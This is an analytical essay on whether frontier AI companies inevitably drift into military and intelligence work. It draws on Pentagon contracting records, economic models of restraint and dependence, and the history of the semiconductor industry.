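# Do frontier AI companies inevitably drift into national security work, and what follows?

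## The claim, and how it can be tested

Frontier AI companies train general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best-known American ones. Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules for customers barred "military and warfare" use outright, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Google had its own ban on AI for weapons until 2025. By May 2026, both companies had agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which hold secret information and which outsiders cannot inspect.

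One explanation is that any company whose AI becomes good enough will inevitably end up working for its country's armed forces and intelligence agencies, whatever its founders promised. The other is that a few executives in one country made choices over about two years, and might have chosen differently. The first explanation is a reason to put little weight on a company's promise to limit military use, and probably to worry about its other promises too. If the second is right, it is worth asking which contracts, laws and owners help a promise last.

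### From office work to targeting

National security work is work for armed forces, intelligence agencies or their contractors. A good deal of it is paperwork. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, describes a bureaucracy that prints briefing papers, fills in rigid forms and formats talking points. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff chatbots for this sort of task. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) reports in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that over 1.3 million people used the portal within five months and built hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. These figures may overstate how useful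 the portal is. One official told Vincent (2026), for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could not build agents there, and that they could do work that takes four hours on government systems in 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude.

Cyber defence and the analysis of purchasing data are further along the range. Both were among the tasks in OpenAI's 2025 pilot, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Intelligence analysis comes next, along with the planning and conduct of attacks. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy memo covers the whole range, with seven lead projects grouped under warfighting, intelligence and enterprise. GenAI.mil is one of the enterprise projects. Agent Network, a warfighting project, is meant to help with decisions "from campaign planning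 to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Some of this is already happening. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

One model can serve all of these jobs because it does much the same thing in each, taking in text, images or code and producing more text or code. Summarising forty maintenance reports and summarising forty intercepted phone calls are the same operation on different input. The surroundings differ, such as the data the model can reach and the software that carries its output to a clerk or a weapon. Companies do sometimes make special versions, such as Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work that Anthropic introduced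 in June 2025, as R&D World reported. But a company cannot stay out of targeting simply by never building a targeting product. It needs rules on what customers may do with its models, which it usually publishes as a usage policy.

People disagree about where the rule should draw the line. When OpenAI replaced its ban on "military and warfare" with a narrower one on weapons and harm, a spokesperson said the company wanted clarity and the ability to pursue some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that it would be disingenuous for a company to help run warfighting platforms while denying any part in weapons, because command systems are part of the weapon. She has a point about command systems, but taken to its limit, her argument would also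 make a spell-checker on an army laptop part of a weapon, and there would be no way to distinguish a company that formats talking points from one that helps pick targets.

### How the Pentagon buys a model

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement". Congress's auditors explain in GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that federal purchasing regulations do not apply to such agreements, so the two sides negotiate the terms from scratch. That appeals to companies that dislike the government's demands on intellectual property, its slow awards and its special accounting rules. A company can also write its own limits on use into the deal, if the Pentagon agrees to them. But the auditors warn of weaker accountability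 and transparency.

A small agreement of this kind can grow, because the Pentagon may give the same company production work without a new competition if it awarded the prototype competitively and the prototype succeeds. Since March 2025 these agreements have been the Pentagon's default for projects on its software purchasing track, and its spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. GAO found that the Pentagon does not systematically track the standard contracts that grow out of prototypes, so it does not know how often a pilot turns into lasting business, and those who argue that pilots lead to such business have no base rate to cite.

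A contract's ceiling is the most it can pay, and the Pentagon may order much less. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, of which $1,999,998, or about 1%, was committed that day. According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, the total committed was still $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, although the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement by a year. That figure is best treated as a minimum, because the Pentagon amended the agreements as the work expanded, and the government blacked out its descriptions of the new items before The Intercept received them.

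Money also reaches AI companies through other firms. Claude reached classified systems through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and soldiers can use several companies' models in Palantir's Maven Smart System or the Army's Ask Sage workspace. Microsoft resells OpenAI's software. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, OpenAI has revised its agreement with Microsoft so that it can also sell to national security customers through rival cloud providers, including Amazon. So a company can have its model on a classified network without holding a Pentagon contract for it, and the public record of the sale may name only the reseller.

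After signing an agreement, a company still needs authorisation for each Pentagon cloud environment where its model will run. The Pentagon sorts these environments by "impact level": level 5 for sensitive but unclassified data, level 6 for classified data, and level 7 for top secret and other highly sensitive material. When the Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight companies would deploy on levels 6 and 7, DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had authorisation. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, a level 5 system, only at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), more than a year after OpenAI's first Pentagon agreement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants much shorter delays. The January 2026 memo sets a target of 30 days from a model's public release to its military deployment, and creates a monthly board that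 can waive any requirement not fixed by statute.

### Three measures of drift

Drift is movement on three separate measures: taking national security work (entry), dropping limits on that work (loosening), and needing the customer who buys it (dependence).

An invented company shows that entry, dependence and loosening need not happen together. Calder has sales of $5 billion a year and a usage policy that forbids targeting. The Navy accounts for $50 million of those sales, using Calder's model for maintenance paperwork. Calder has entered national security work, but its policy is intact and the Navy provides only 1% of its sales. Then a cheaper rival takes most of Calder's commercial customers, and total sales fall to $200 million a year. The Navy buys exactly what it bought before, but it now accounts for 25% of sales, and Calder's managers will be more reluctant to displease it. Dependence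 has risen with no change in the work or the rules. If business instead stays good and Calder removes the ban on targeting, hoping for orders that never come, its policy has loosened without any rise in dependence.

Real companies show similar gaps. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use about seventeen months before its $200 million agreement. Entry also need not bring in much money. In September 2026, OpenAI offered American public agencies of all kinds free licences and half-price usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026).

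Sometimes, though, the customer ties two of the measures together. In the January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such terms let the government use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits from the company. If officials apply the order strictly, companies will have to loosen their limits to get a contract, which is a stronger pressure than "drift" suggests. Officials may not always do so. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement still rules out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons.

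### Four suspected pressures

Revenue is the obvious pressure, since frontier models are expensive to train and a government is a large customer that pays reliably. Regulation may be a less visible pressure, because a company that hopes for favourable rules has a reason to be useful to the people who write them. Patriotism is another, as executives and engineers may sincerely want their own country's forces to have the best tools. The last is state leverage, a government's ability to reward or punish a company through contracts, licences, investigations, bans or compulsion.

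Outsiders will struggle to tell these motives apart. In its May 2026 notice, the Pentagon said that it and its suppliers share a conviction that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security, but a company that signed for the money would have little reason to object to that statement.

### What "inevitable" would have to mean

People use "inevitable" loosely. Kahn called the Pentagon's expansion of classified AI work "necessary and, frankly, inevitable", but she was talking about the Pentagon as a customer. A department with three million staff was always likely to want tools that its people already use at home. It doesn't follow that any particular company had to supply them. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A customer with several suppliers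 can do without one that refuses, but it can also punish that company and still have the others to rely on.

In its strict form, the claim is that every company that stays at the frontier will enter national security work, loosen its restrictions and become dependent within a stated period, whatever its leaders decide. Without a stated period, a defender could answer every counterexample with "not yet". Five years from a company's first frontier model seems fair in an industry this young, though the number is a judgement call.

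In that form, the claim fails if a company stays out of national security work, leaves it after entering, or supplies the military while keeping its limits, and avoids ruin. Ruin should mean losing the ability to train frontier models. Losing a contract is an ordinary consequence of a choice. Anthropic is the obvious case to examine because it lost its place on the classified networks after insisting on two limits. If a company refused the work and then collapsed, that would support the claim only if the refusal caused the collapse.

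A weaker claim is that, under present American conditions, most frontier companies will drift on at least one measure. A single holdout would not refute this, so testing it requires measuring the share of companies that drift. That share may differ by measure, with nearly all companies entering national security work but few depending on it.

### The evidence and its weak points

| Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
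|---|---|
| Economic theory | Different assumptions about costs and rivals can give opposite predictions |
| Histories of semiconductors, satellites, search and cloud computing | There are few cases, and each differs from AI in its technology and its period |
| Contract and revenue figures | Ceilings exceed orders, and resale and secrecy obscure the rest |
| Company rules | A company can rewrite them overnight, fail to enforce them or sign a private contract that departs from them |
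| Surveys | What people tell a pollster may not match what they do at work or as customers |
| Court rulings | Judges decide narrow legal questions, and a higher court may reverse them |
| Experiments on AI models | A model may behave differently in a test and in a secret deployment |

Even original documents may be incomplete or differ from the final contract. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. Many were heavily blacked out, including an entire section on "System Oversight" in an OpenAI amendment. Two documents indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to make its model refuse fewer requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Outsiders cannot check that claim against the full contract.

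The histories are also a biased sample, because the cases became famous when companies went into national security work. Suppose forty companies had something an army wanted, ten sold it, and historians wrote only about those ten. A reader would find that every company went in, when the true rate was one in four. The Pentagon's announcements have the same defect, since a list of eight companies that signed leaves out any that declined or were never approached. Nor are all eight frontier AI companies in the sense used here, because Nvidia mostly sells chips and Oracle mostly sells databases and rents out computing. The remedy is to start with every company that could have done the work and track what each one did. That is difficult, because a company that turned down an officer's phone call thirty years ago probably kept no record of it.

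## What economic theory predicts

A company with an offer of military work can add up the gains and losses as it would for any other deal. It should accept when

M + B + pL > C

M is the yearly profit on the contract, after the cost of following the government's rules. B is the yearly value of side benefits such as access to officials, goodwill among regulators and data on hard problems. L is what the company would lose in a year if the government punished it for refusing, and p is the chance of that punishment if it refuses. The product pL is the expected penalty that the company avoids by accepting the contract. C is the yearly cost of staff departures, lost customers and a damaged reputation.

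Executives do weigh these factors. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms. The Pentagon's large market, its money and the credibility of supplying the armed forces attracted them, while slow funding and defence-only regulations put them off. C includes the risk of a staff revolt. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that AI companies may fear revolts like the one at Google in 2018 over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. C also includes any recruiting advantage a company would have gained by refusing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that Anthropic's limits could help it recruit idealistic engineers.

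Calder, the invented company, has sales of $5 billion a year and a ban on targeting. Suppose the Pentagon offers it a contract on condition that it drops the ban. Calder expects $30 million a year in profit from the contract and values the side benefits at $20 million. But it also expects to spend $50 million replacing engineers who quit, and to lose $60 million in profit from customers who disapprove. If there is no penalty for refusing, Calder turns the offer down, because the $110 million in losses exceeds the $50 million in gains. It would still refuse if the contract were twice as profitable.

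Then an official warns that if Calder refuses, the government will stop federal contractors from using its models, which would cost Calder $600 million a year in profit. Calder's directors see a one-in-three chance that the official means it. Avoiding the expected penalty of $200 million raises the gains from accepting to $250 million, so Calder signs the same contract it would have refused without the threat. It would have signed at any chance above one in ten.

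A successful threat is hard to detect afterwards. If Calder signs, the government never imposes the ban it threatened, and the public record shows only that the company won a contract.

The rule also helps in judging predictions. Takshashila Institution's *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026) starts from the premise that the US government is too lucrative a market to lose, which is an argument about M. That argument is weak for a company like Calder, because M is small compared with its other business, but the prediction could still come true because of pL.

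### When a rival will take the contract

M and C both depend on what other companies do. Suppose Calder has one rival, Marlow, with an equally good model and the same ban. Suppose also that staff and customers mind less than in the last example, and that nobody is making threats. The table gives each company's yearly gain in tens of millions of dollars, with Calder's first.

| | Marlow keeps the ban | Marlow drops the ban |
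|---|---|---|
| **Calder keeps the ban** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Calder drops the ban** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both companies keep the ban, the Pentagon has to buy on their terms and splits its orders between them. If only one drops it, that company takes nearly all the orders. If both drop it, they split the orders again, but each has upset its staff and customers.

Calder does better by dropping the ban whether Marlow keeps it (7 rather than 5) or drops it (3 rather than 1). Marlow faces the same choice, so both drop the ban and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because the buyer can shop around. As Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out, a buyer that dislikes one contract can find another that suits it.

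Real companies may not prefer a world in which everyone keeps the limit. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company race, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which safe development earns 1.0 a round if the other company is also safe and 0.6 if it isn't. Unsafe development earns 2.4 if the other company is safe and 2.0 if it isn't. As in Calder's table, being unsafe earns more whatever the other company does, but here two unsafe companies also earn twice as much per round as two safe ones. The only drawback is a risk that builds up over the race. If military work has payoffs like these, a company that loosens its limit and blames its rivals probably wanted to loosen it anyway. A company in Calder's position should welcome a law that binds it and its rivals equally, so a company's lobbying is a useful clue to which position it is in.

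Such a law would change the payoffs. With a fine of $25 million a year for dropping the ban, Calder would get 4.5 instead of 7 from dropping it if Marlow keeps it, and 0.5 instead of 3 if Marlow also drops it. Calder would then do better by keeping the ban, whatever Marlow does. A pledge with no penalty would not change the payoffs.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help AI companies cooperate on safety, and four of them match numbers in the table. Cooperation is easier when companies gain more from shared restraint (the 5), when a company loses less by being the only one to show restraint (the 1), when it gains less by being the only one to abandon it (the 7), and when the result is worse if they all abandon it (the 3). The remaining factor, trust, doesn't change Calder's choice in a single round, because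 Calder gains by dropping the ban even if it is certain that Marlow won't. Trust matters when the companies expect to face the same choice again.

Suppose contracts come up every year, and each company keeps the ban until the other drops it, then drops it for good. Let d be the value today of a dollar received next year. Keeping the ban forever is worth 5/(1 − d). Dropping it is worth 7 in the first year and 3 in every later year, for a total of 7 + 3d/(1 − d). Keeping the ban is at least as good whenever d is 1/2 or more, and few companies value next year's dollar at less than fifty cents.

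Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If Marlow needs k years to discover that Calder has dropped the ban, Calder collects 7 in each of those years, and restraint requires d^k to be at least 1/2. With d at 0.8, restraint can last if the delay is three years (0.51) but not four (0.41). Work on classified networks could easily stay hidden that long. Even with perfect information, repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if each company expects the other to drop the ban, neither gains by keeping it.

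*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly finds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the paper's model, two AI companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between. Under restraint, the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety until safety or its rival catches up. Both companies hold back because they fear a shared disaster. Marlow's targeting contract would not end Calder's profits, so companies have less reason to keep limits on military use than limits on speed.

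The outcome also changes if Calder's model is so much better that the Pentagon would rather accept the ban than use Marlow's. Calder then gets most of the orders even with the ban, and dropping it would upset staff for little extra business. Askell and colleagues likewise note that a company far ahead in a race has less reason to trade safety for speed. But a big lead also gives the government more reason to use threats, which raises p, the chance of punishment. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how a private model can become so important that officials see its safety limits as constraints on the state.

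### What gives a customer power over its supplier

In 1933 the British economist Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony" for a market with one dominant buyer. A company that makes tank turrets has no civilian customers to turn to if it dislikes the army's terms, and the government controls its sales to other armies. The army can therefore push down the price, and presumably weaken any other conditions the supplier sets.

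In *Defense Market(s)*, Driessnack (2025) treats the Pentagon as a buyer of this kind, with the added power to change the rules of the market. But he confines the claim to goods that only armed forces use, and a general-purpose AI model looks more like a readily available commercial good. Bowne says that the Pentagon has to approach the AI industry as "*a* customer, not *the* customer". Single-buyer power should therefore be strongest over versions made for classified work and weak over the model that everyone else buys. The government also has a legal power that doesn't depend on how much it normally buys. Driessnack notes that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make private businesses give certain orders priority.

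A customer can also gain power over a supplier after the deal, if the supplier has made an investment that is worth less to other customers. Economists call this hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press that costs its owner $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 a day to run. The owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the cost. Once the press is in place, the next-best offer is $3,500 a day. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut the payment by nearly $2,000 a day, and the owner will accept because every alternative is worse.

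The example is about price, but a customer could instead demand looser limits on use. The press owner would agree to any new condition that cost less than $2,000 a day. For an AI company, the equivalents of the press are staff with security clearances, authorisation for classified clouds and special versions of its model. The underlying model is much less exposed because the company can quickly use it to serve another customer. Hold-up should therefore affect the defence unit most, and appear when contracts come up for renewal.

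A supplier can also hold up its buyer. Klein and colleagues note that a press owner can do this to a newspaper, which cannot wait while a court decides who broke the contract. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, describes something similar in weapons buying. Companies compete to develop a weapon, but the Pentagon then negotiates production prices with the one winner, which earns more than a competitive return. The supplier of an AI model can likewise hold up an army that has trained its staff on the model and built its software around it.

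Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, offer a broader theory, resource dependence, which doesn't require any special investment. It holds that organisations adapt to the demands of whoever controls the resources they need. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, *The external control of organizations*, dependence varies with how important the resource is, how few parties control it and how much discretion they have over who gets it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that a resource may be a tiny part of what an organisation uses and still be critical if the organisation can't function without it. For example, a government might account for only 1% of a company's sales but still decide whether the company gets a permit for its next data centre.

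Pfeffer and Salancik supported the theory with two studies. In one, Israeli managers whose companies sold more to the government said they would give up more return to invest in a government development area. In the other, American defence contractors that depended more on the government sent more positive replies to women looking for jobs, which affirmative action law encouraged. Both findings are correlations, and neither involved a military demand from the government. In the American case, dependence may simply have made companies more law-abiding.

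The most worrying part of the theory for drift is Nienhüser's point that complying invites further demands, because the other side learns that pressure works. The theory also attributes far more of an organisation's behaviour to its circumstances than to its leaders, so it comes closer than anything else in this section to predicting that drift is inevitable. But it still leaves managers with options, such as finding other sources of what they need or only appearing to comply. Nienhüser complains that the book never works out when organisations will comply and when they will resist, so we can use the theory to predict where pressure will be greatest, but not which companies will give way.

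### Promises that stop paying

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that the best plan for a government to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, even if its goals stay the same and it has made no mistakes. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and people would stay away if they believed it would never build levees. But they know the government will build levees once there are houses to protect, so they build the houses and the government then builds the levees.

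The paper is about governments, but a company's promise can fail in the same way. Calder announces its ban on targeting when it is small and needs to attract researchers who care about such limits, and they join. Five years later, they have mortgages and would lose shares by leaving, and the Pentagon offers a large contract. The ban now costs Calder money, and the company has already had most of the benefit. Dropping the ban can become the profitable choice even if Calder's values haven't changed. The incentive is stronger if training costs have risen or a rival has cut its prices.

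The Pentagon could be in the same position as the people building houses. If it comes to rely on Calder's model, it may expect Calder to drop a limit on the model's use rather than cut off troops during a war.

In the flood plain example, a law against building solves the problem by removing the later choice. A company could similarly bind itself with a contract that a third party can enforce, or a charter that its managers can't amend alone. Reputation can also help if Calder will need to recruit idealistic researchers again, but little else protects a ban that exists only on its website.

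### Patriotism

The predictions so far rest on the assumption that companies care only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption to study the worst case, but they don't find it plausible, and they warn that it can be self-fulfilling. Bowne found that the chance to support national security attracted AI firms. His finding may overstate the attraction, because he was in the US armed forces and firms hostile to the military may have been less willing to talk to him. Still, there is no good reason to think that every firm he spoke to was pretending.

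Patriotism adds a term to the left side of the decision rule for the value a company's leaders place on helping, regardless of what it earns them. A patriotic company should volunteer before anyone threatens it, accept work at a loss, and turn away profitable customers in hostile countries even when the sale is legal. A profit-seeking company should leave when the work stops paying. A frightened company should do the minimum and return to its old limits if a court removes the threat.

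Patriotism can also be a reason to refuse. An executive who believes that mass surveillance harms Americans might refuse to support it for the country's sake, at the company's expense. Officials may use the word more narrowly. When Hegseth called for a "more patriotic" service, as Chatham House reports, he was rejecting a company that had insisted on limits. Sincere patriotism makes a company more likely to enter national security work, but it has no clear effect on whether the company will loosen its limits and gives no reason to expect dependence.

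### Why companies might stay away

The same theories can support the opposite prediction, that frontier AI companies will avoid defence work, because their civilian market is huge and their skilled staff are scarce and can leave. Driessnack observes that even Palantir and SpaceX, which sell a lot to the government, owe their valuations to expected civilian sales. Bowne reports that slow defence contracting has already driven some talented engineers out of companies that do it, and has bankrupted start-ups waiting for contracts.

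Foreign customers may also object. Suppose 40% of Calder's sales, or $2 billion, come from abroad. If Calder lost 2.5% of those sales because of its military work, it would lose $50 million, as much as the Navy pays it.

A state that needs the product also has less power over its maker. Nienhüser cites the sociologist Richard Emerson's rule that one party depends on another more when it badly wants what the other controls, and less when it can get it elsewhere. That applies to the Pentagon as much as to its suppliers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* warns that a state which builds its systems around an outside model depends on the supplier continuing to accept the state's policies, and proposes designs that make models replaceable.

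The weak point in this theory is that a large civilian business gives a government more to damage. Calder could do without $30 million in contract profit, but the official's threat put $600 million from its other customers at risk. As the civilian market grows, M matters less, but L may grow too.

### What each mechanism predicts

Some of these mechanisms predict the same event. If Calder drops its ban a week after a threat and a month after Marlow drops its own ban, either fear of the threat or rivalry with Marlow could explain it. The best evidence of the cause will often be the order of events, which companies drop their limits, and which limits they drop first.

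| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Companies enter when contracts are large relative to their other business, and leave when the work stops paying | They enter for small sums and stay despite losses |
| Fear of a penalty | Limits fall soon after threats, and return if a court removes the threat | Companies loosen before any threat, or hold out under a serious one |
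| Rivalry | Companies loosen in quick succession, and support a law that would bind them all | A company keeps its limits for years while equally good rivals supply without them |
| A single dominant buyer | Limits fall first on products made only for the military | Military terms loosen just as much for products with many civilian buyers |
| Hold-up | The customer demands more at renewal, after the company has spent heavily on defence work | Terms hold at renewal, or the supplier gets better ones |
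| Resource dependence | Compliance rises with the government's share of sales or its control over something critical, and one concession leads to another | Compliance has no relation to either |
| The commitment problem | Companies drop promises that they can change alone, while promises fixed by law or charter last | Unenforced promises survive when they become expensive |
| Patriotism | Companies volunteer early, accept losses and refuse customers in hostile countries | They help only when paid or threatened |
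| The civilian pull | Companies with large civilian and foreign sales stay out or keep their limits, and the state accepts limits from a supplier that it can't replace | Those companies enter and loosen as readily as others |

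## Semiconductors: an industry that outgrew its military customers

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts transistors and the connections between them on a single piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold, but by 1978 it bought only about a tenth. The companies' declining dependence on the military is evidence against the view that military suppliers grow steadily more dependent on it.

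### Why the first buyers paid so much

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit in 1958, and the next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce them. The Army, Navy and Air Force were all paying for research on smaller electronics at the time. But *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) reports that neither inventor's project had government support, and that every technology the services pushed failed. The government may have contributed most to the invention by making it widely known how badly it wanted smaller circuits.

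Private customers were sceptical of integrated circuits. *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper (Slomovic, 1988), reports that IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. Two government decisions started large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon missions would use integrated circuits, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

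Both buyers needed electronics that were reliable as well as light. A 1952 study found that vacuum tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors were much more reliable, but a large system had so many of them, with so many joints, that something often failed. If a guidance computer had 10,000 joints, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10%. A chip replaces many of those joints with connections made in the factory. The historian Leslie Berlin says in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) that the Pentagon was "willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit".

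The US government paid high prices for early integrated circuits. The Navy ordered 64 from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each, according to EEJournal. The Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that Apollo used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, which comes to $4 million to $6 million. By November 1965, industrial customers could buy some circuits for a dollar, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965).

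Government orders had helped bring chip prices down. High early prices justified the first investments, and large orders gave companies the practice they needed to cut costs. The government also insisted on a second supplier for its chips, which spread the know-how between companies. Civilian customers could then afford the chips that the government had paid the industry to learn to make, so the government became a less important customer.

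### From the whole market to a tenth of it

The economist John Tilton compiled the usual figures for the 1960s, which Slomovic reprints. The last column below is total sales minus government purchases.

| Year | US integrated-circuit sales ($m) | Bought by the government ($m) | Government share | Bought by everyone else ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
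| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

People often cite these as military shares, but they include NASA and several civilian agencies, so the military share was lower. The government figures for the first three years are Tilton's estimates. Another series, from Langlois and Steinmueller, puts the government share at 55% in 1965, well below Tilton's 72%, then at 36% in 1969, 20% in 1974 and 10% in 1978. The two series differ on how fast the share fell in the mid-1960s, but they give about the same share by the end of the decade.

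The government's share of chip purchases fell from 100% to 37% even though its purchases grew 29-fold, because the industry as a whole grew 78-fold. So a company could have sold more chips to the government every year and still have become less dependent on it. Even people in the business didn't foresee how quickly the government's share would fall. In 1964, Noyce thought military and space customers might still be buying as much as 55% of integrated circuits in 1970.

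To find flat purchases, we have to look at semiconductors of all kinds, including individual transistors. The government bought $258 million of them in 1960, which was 48% of the market, and $201 million in 1973, which was 6%. Over the same period, sales to everyone else rose from $284 million to $3,257 million. Total sales grew more than sixfold while the government, the largest early customer, spent less even before adjusting for inflation. Ending the comparison in 1973 slightly exaggerates the shift, because that year was the low point. Government purchases more than doubled over the next four years, and their share of the market was back up to 12% in 1977.

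### Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Varian

According to Slomovic, Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind when Kilby developed his integrated circuit. The Air Force then gave the company $1.15 million to develop the invention, and in 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 custom circuits for Minuteman II. By 1965 that missile was the largest single user of integrated circuits.

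Fairchild's main government customer was NASA. The Apollo computer's designer, Eldon Hall, had looked at Texas Instruments first but was disappointed by its slow progress, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. Langlois and Steinmueller describe Fairchild as "shunning military markets". That seems too strong, because they also say it developed its main manufacturing process with military customers in mind.

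Noyce has a reputation for being wary of military research money, and *Entrepreneurship and the Rise of Silicon Valley*, a dissertation on his career, treats the uneasy relationship between American entrepreneurs and their government as one of its main themes. A company can be wary of research contracts and still be happy to sell to the armed forces, because a research contract gives the customer a say in what the company's engineers work on and a purchase of finished chips does not.

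The two strategies had similar results. Texas Instruments and Fairchild together had half the integrated-circuit market in 1964, and in 1975 they were still the two leading American companies selling integrated circuits to others. Starting with missiles didn't confine Texas Instruments to military work, because computer makers and factories soon wanted chips too.

By contrast, Varian Associates, a Silicon Valley company that made microwave tubes for radar, tried to reduce its reliance on military sales and failed. *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich, 2002) reports that the military accounted for 65% of Varian's sales when the Pentagon cut its purchases in 1963. Varian lost $1 million the next year. Its managers diversified, cutting the military share to 46% by 1966 and aiming for about 25% in 1971. But civilian customers were replacing many of their tubes with semiconductors. Varian made another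 large loss in 1971, and new managers raised the military share back to 60%.

Secrecy made it even harder to leave. Lockheed, which built spy satellites in the same valley, got about half its revenue from programmes so secret that the government didn't officially acknowledge them. The Pentagon often stopped such companies from selling sensitive technology to civilians. These companies fit the theory that a single dominant buyer has the most power over products that nobody else wants. The chip makers had the same customer in the same period, but escaped dependence on it because their product had other uses.

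Selling to the military was the American semiconductor industry's route to success, but such an industry could also grow without much of a military market. In the late 1950s, Japanese companies put about two-thirds of their transistors into portable radios, and by the 1980s Japan was threatening the American industry's lead.

### How the government tried to regain its influence

In return for its early spending, the government got lighter and more reliable weapons, first use of the best chips, and several competing suppliers. It lost much of this advantage as its share of the market fell. The Pentagon wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers that would keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon was in service. Chipmakers could make more money from simpler orders. By the late 1970s, the chips in American weapons were falling further behind the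 best ones on the market.

In 1979 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme to develop advanced chips for weapons. Its planned cost was about $200 million, but this rose to nearly $1 billion. Six contractors, including IBM and Texas Instruments, designed and made the first set of chips, and all six delivered working systems. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would copy the technology, so it restricted publication, exports and commercial use, although the contractors had put in about $300 million of their own and wanted to sell the results to civilians. Managers of weapons programmes were also reluctant to try expensive new chips. Slomovic reported in 1988 that only one system, the F-111D jet, was getting new circuit cards with VHSIC chips.

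Intel, which Noyce had co-founded after leaving Fairchild, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) both refused to take part, citing possible security restrictions among their reasons. By 1988 Intel was heading for sales of over $2 billion after growing by 51% in a year, and was about to launch a chip with more than a million transistors. This is good evidence that a leading technology company could turn down a major military programme and stay at the frontier.

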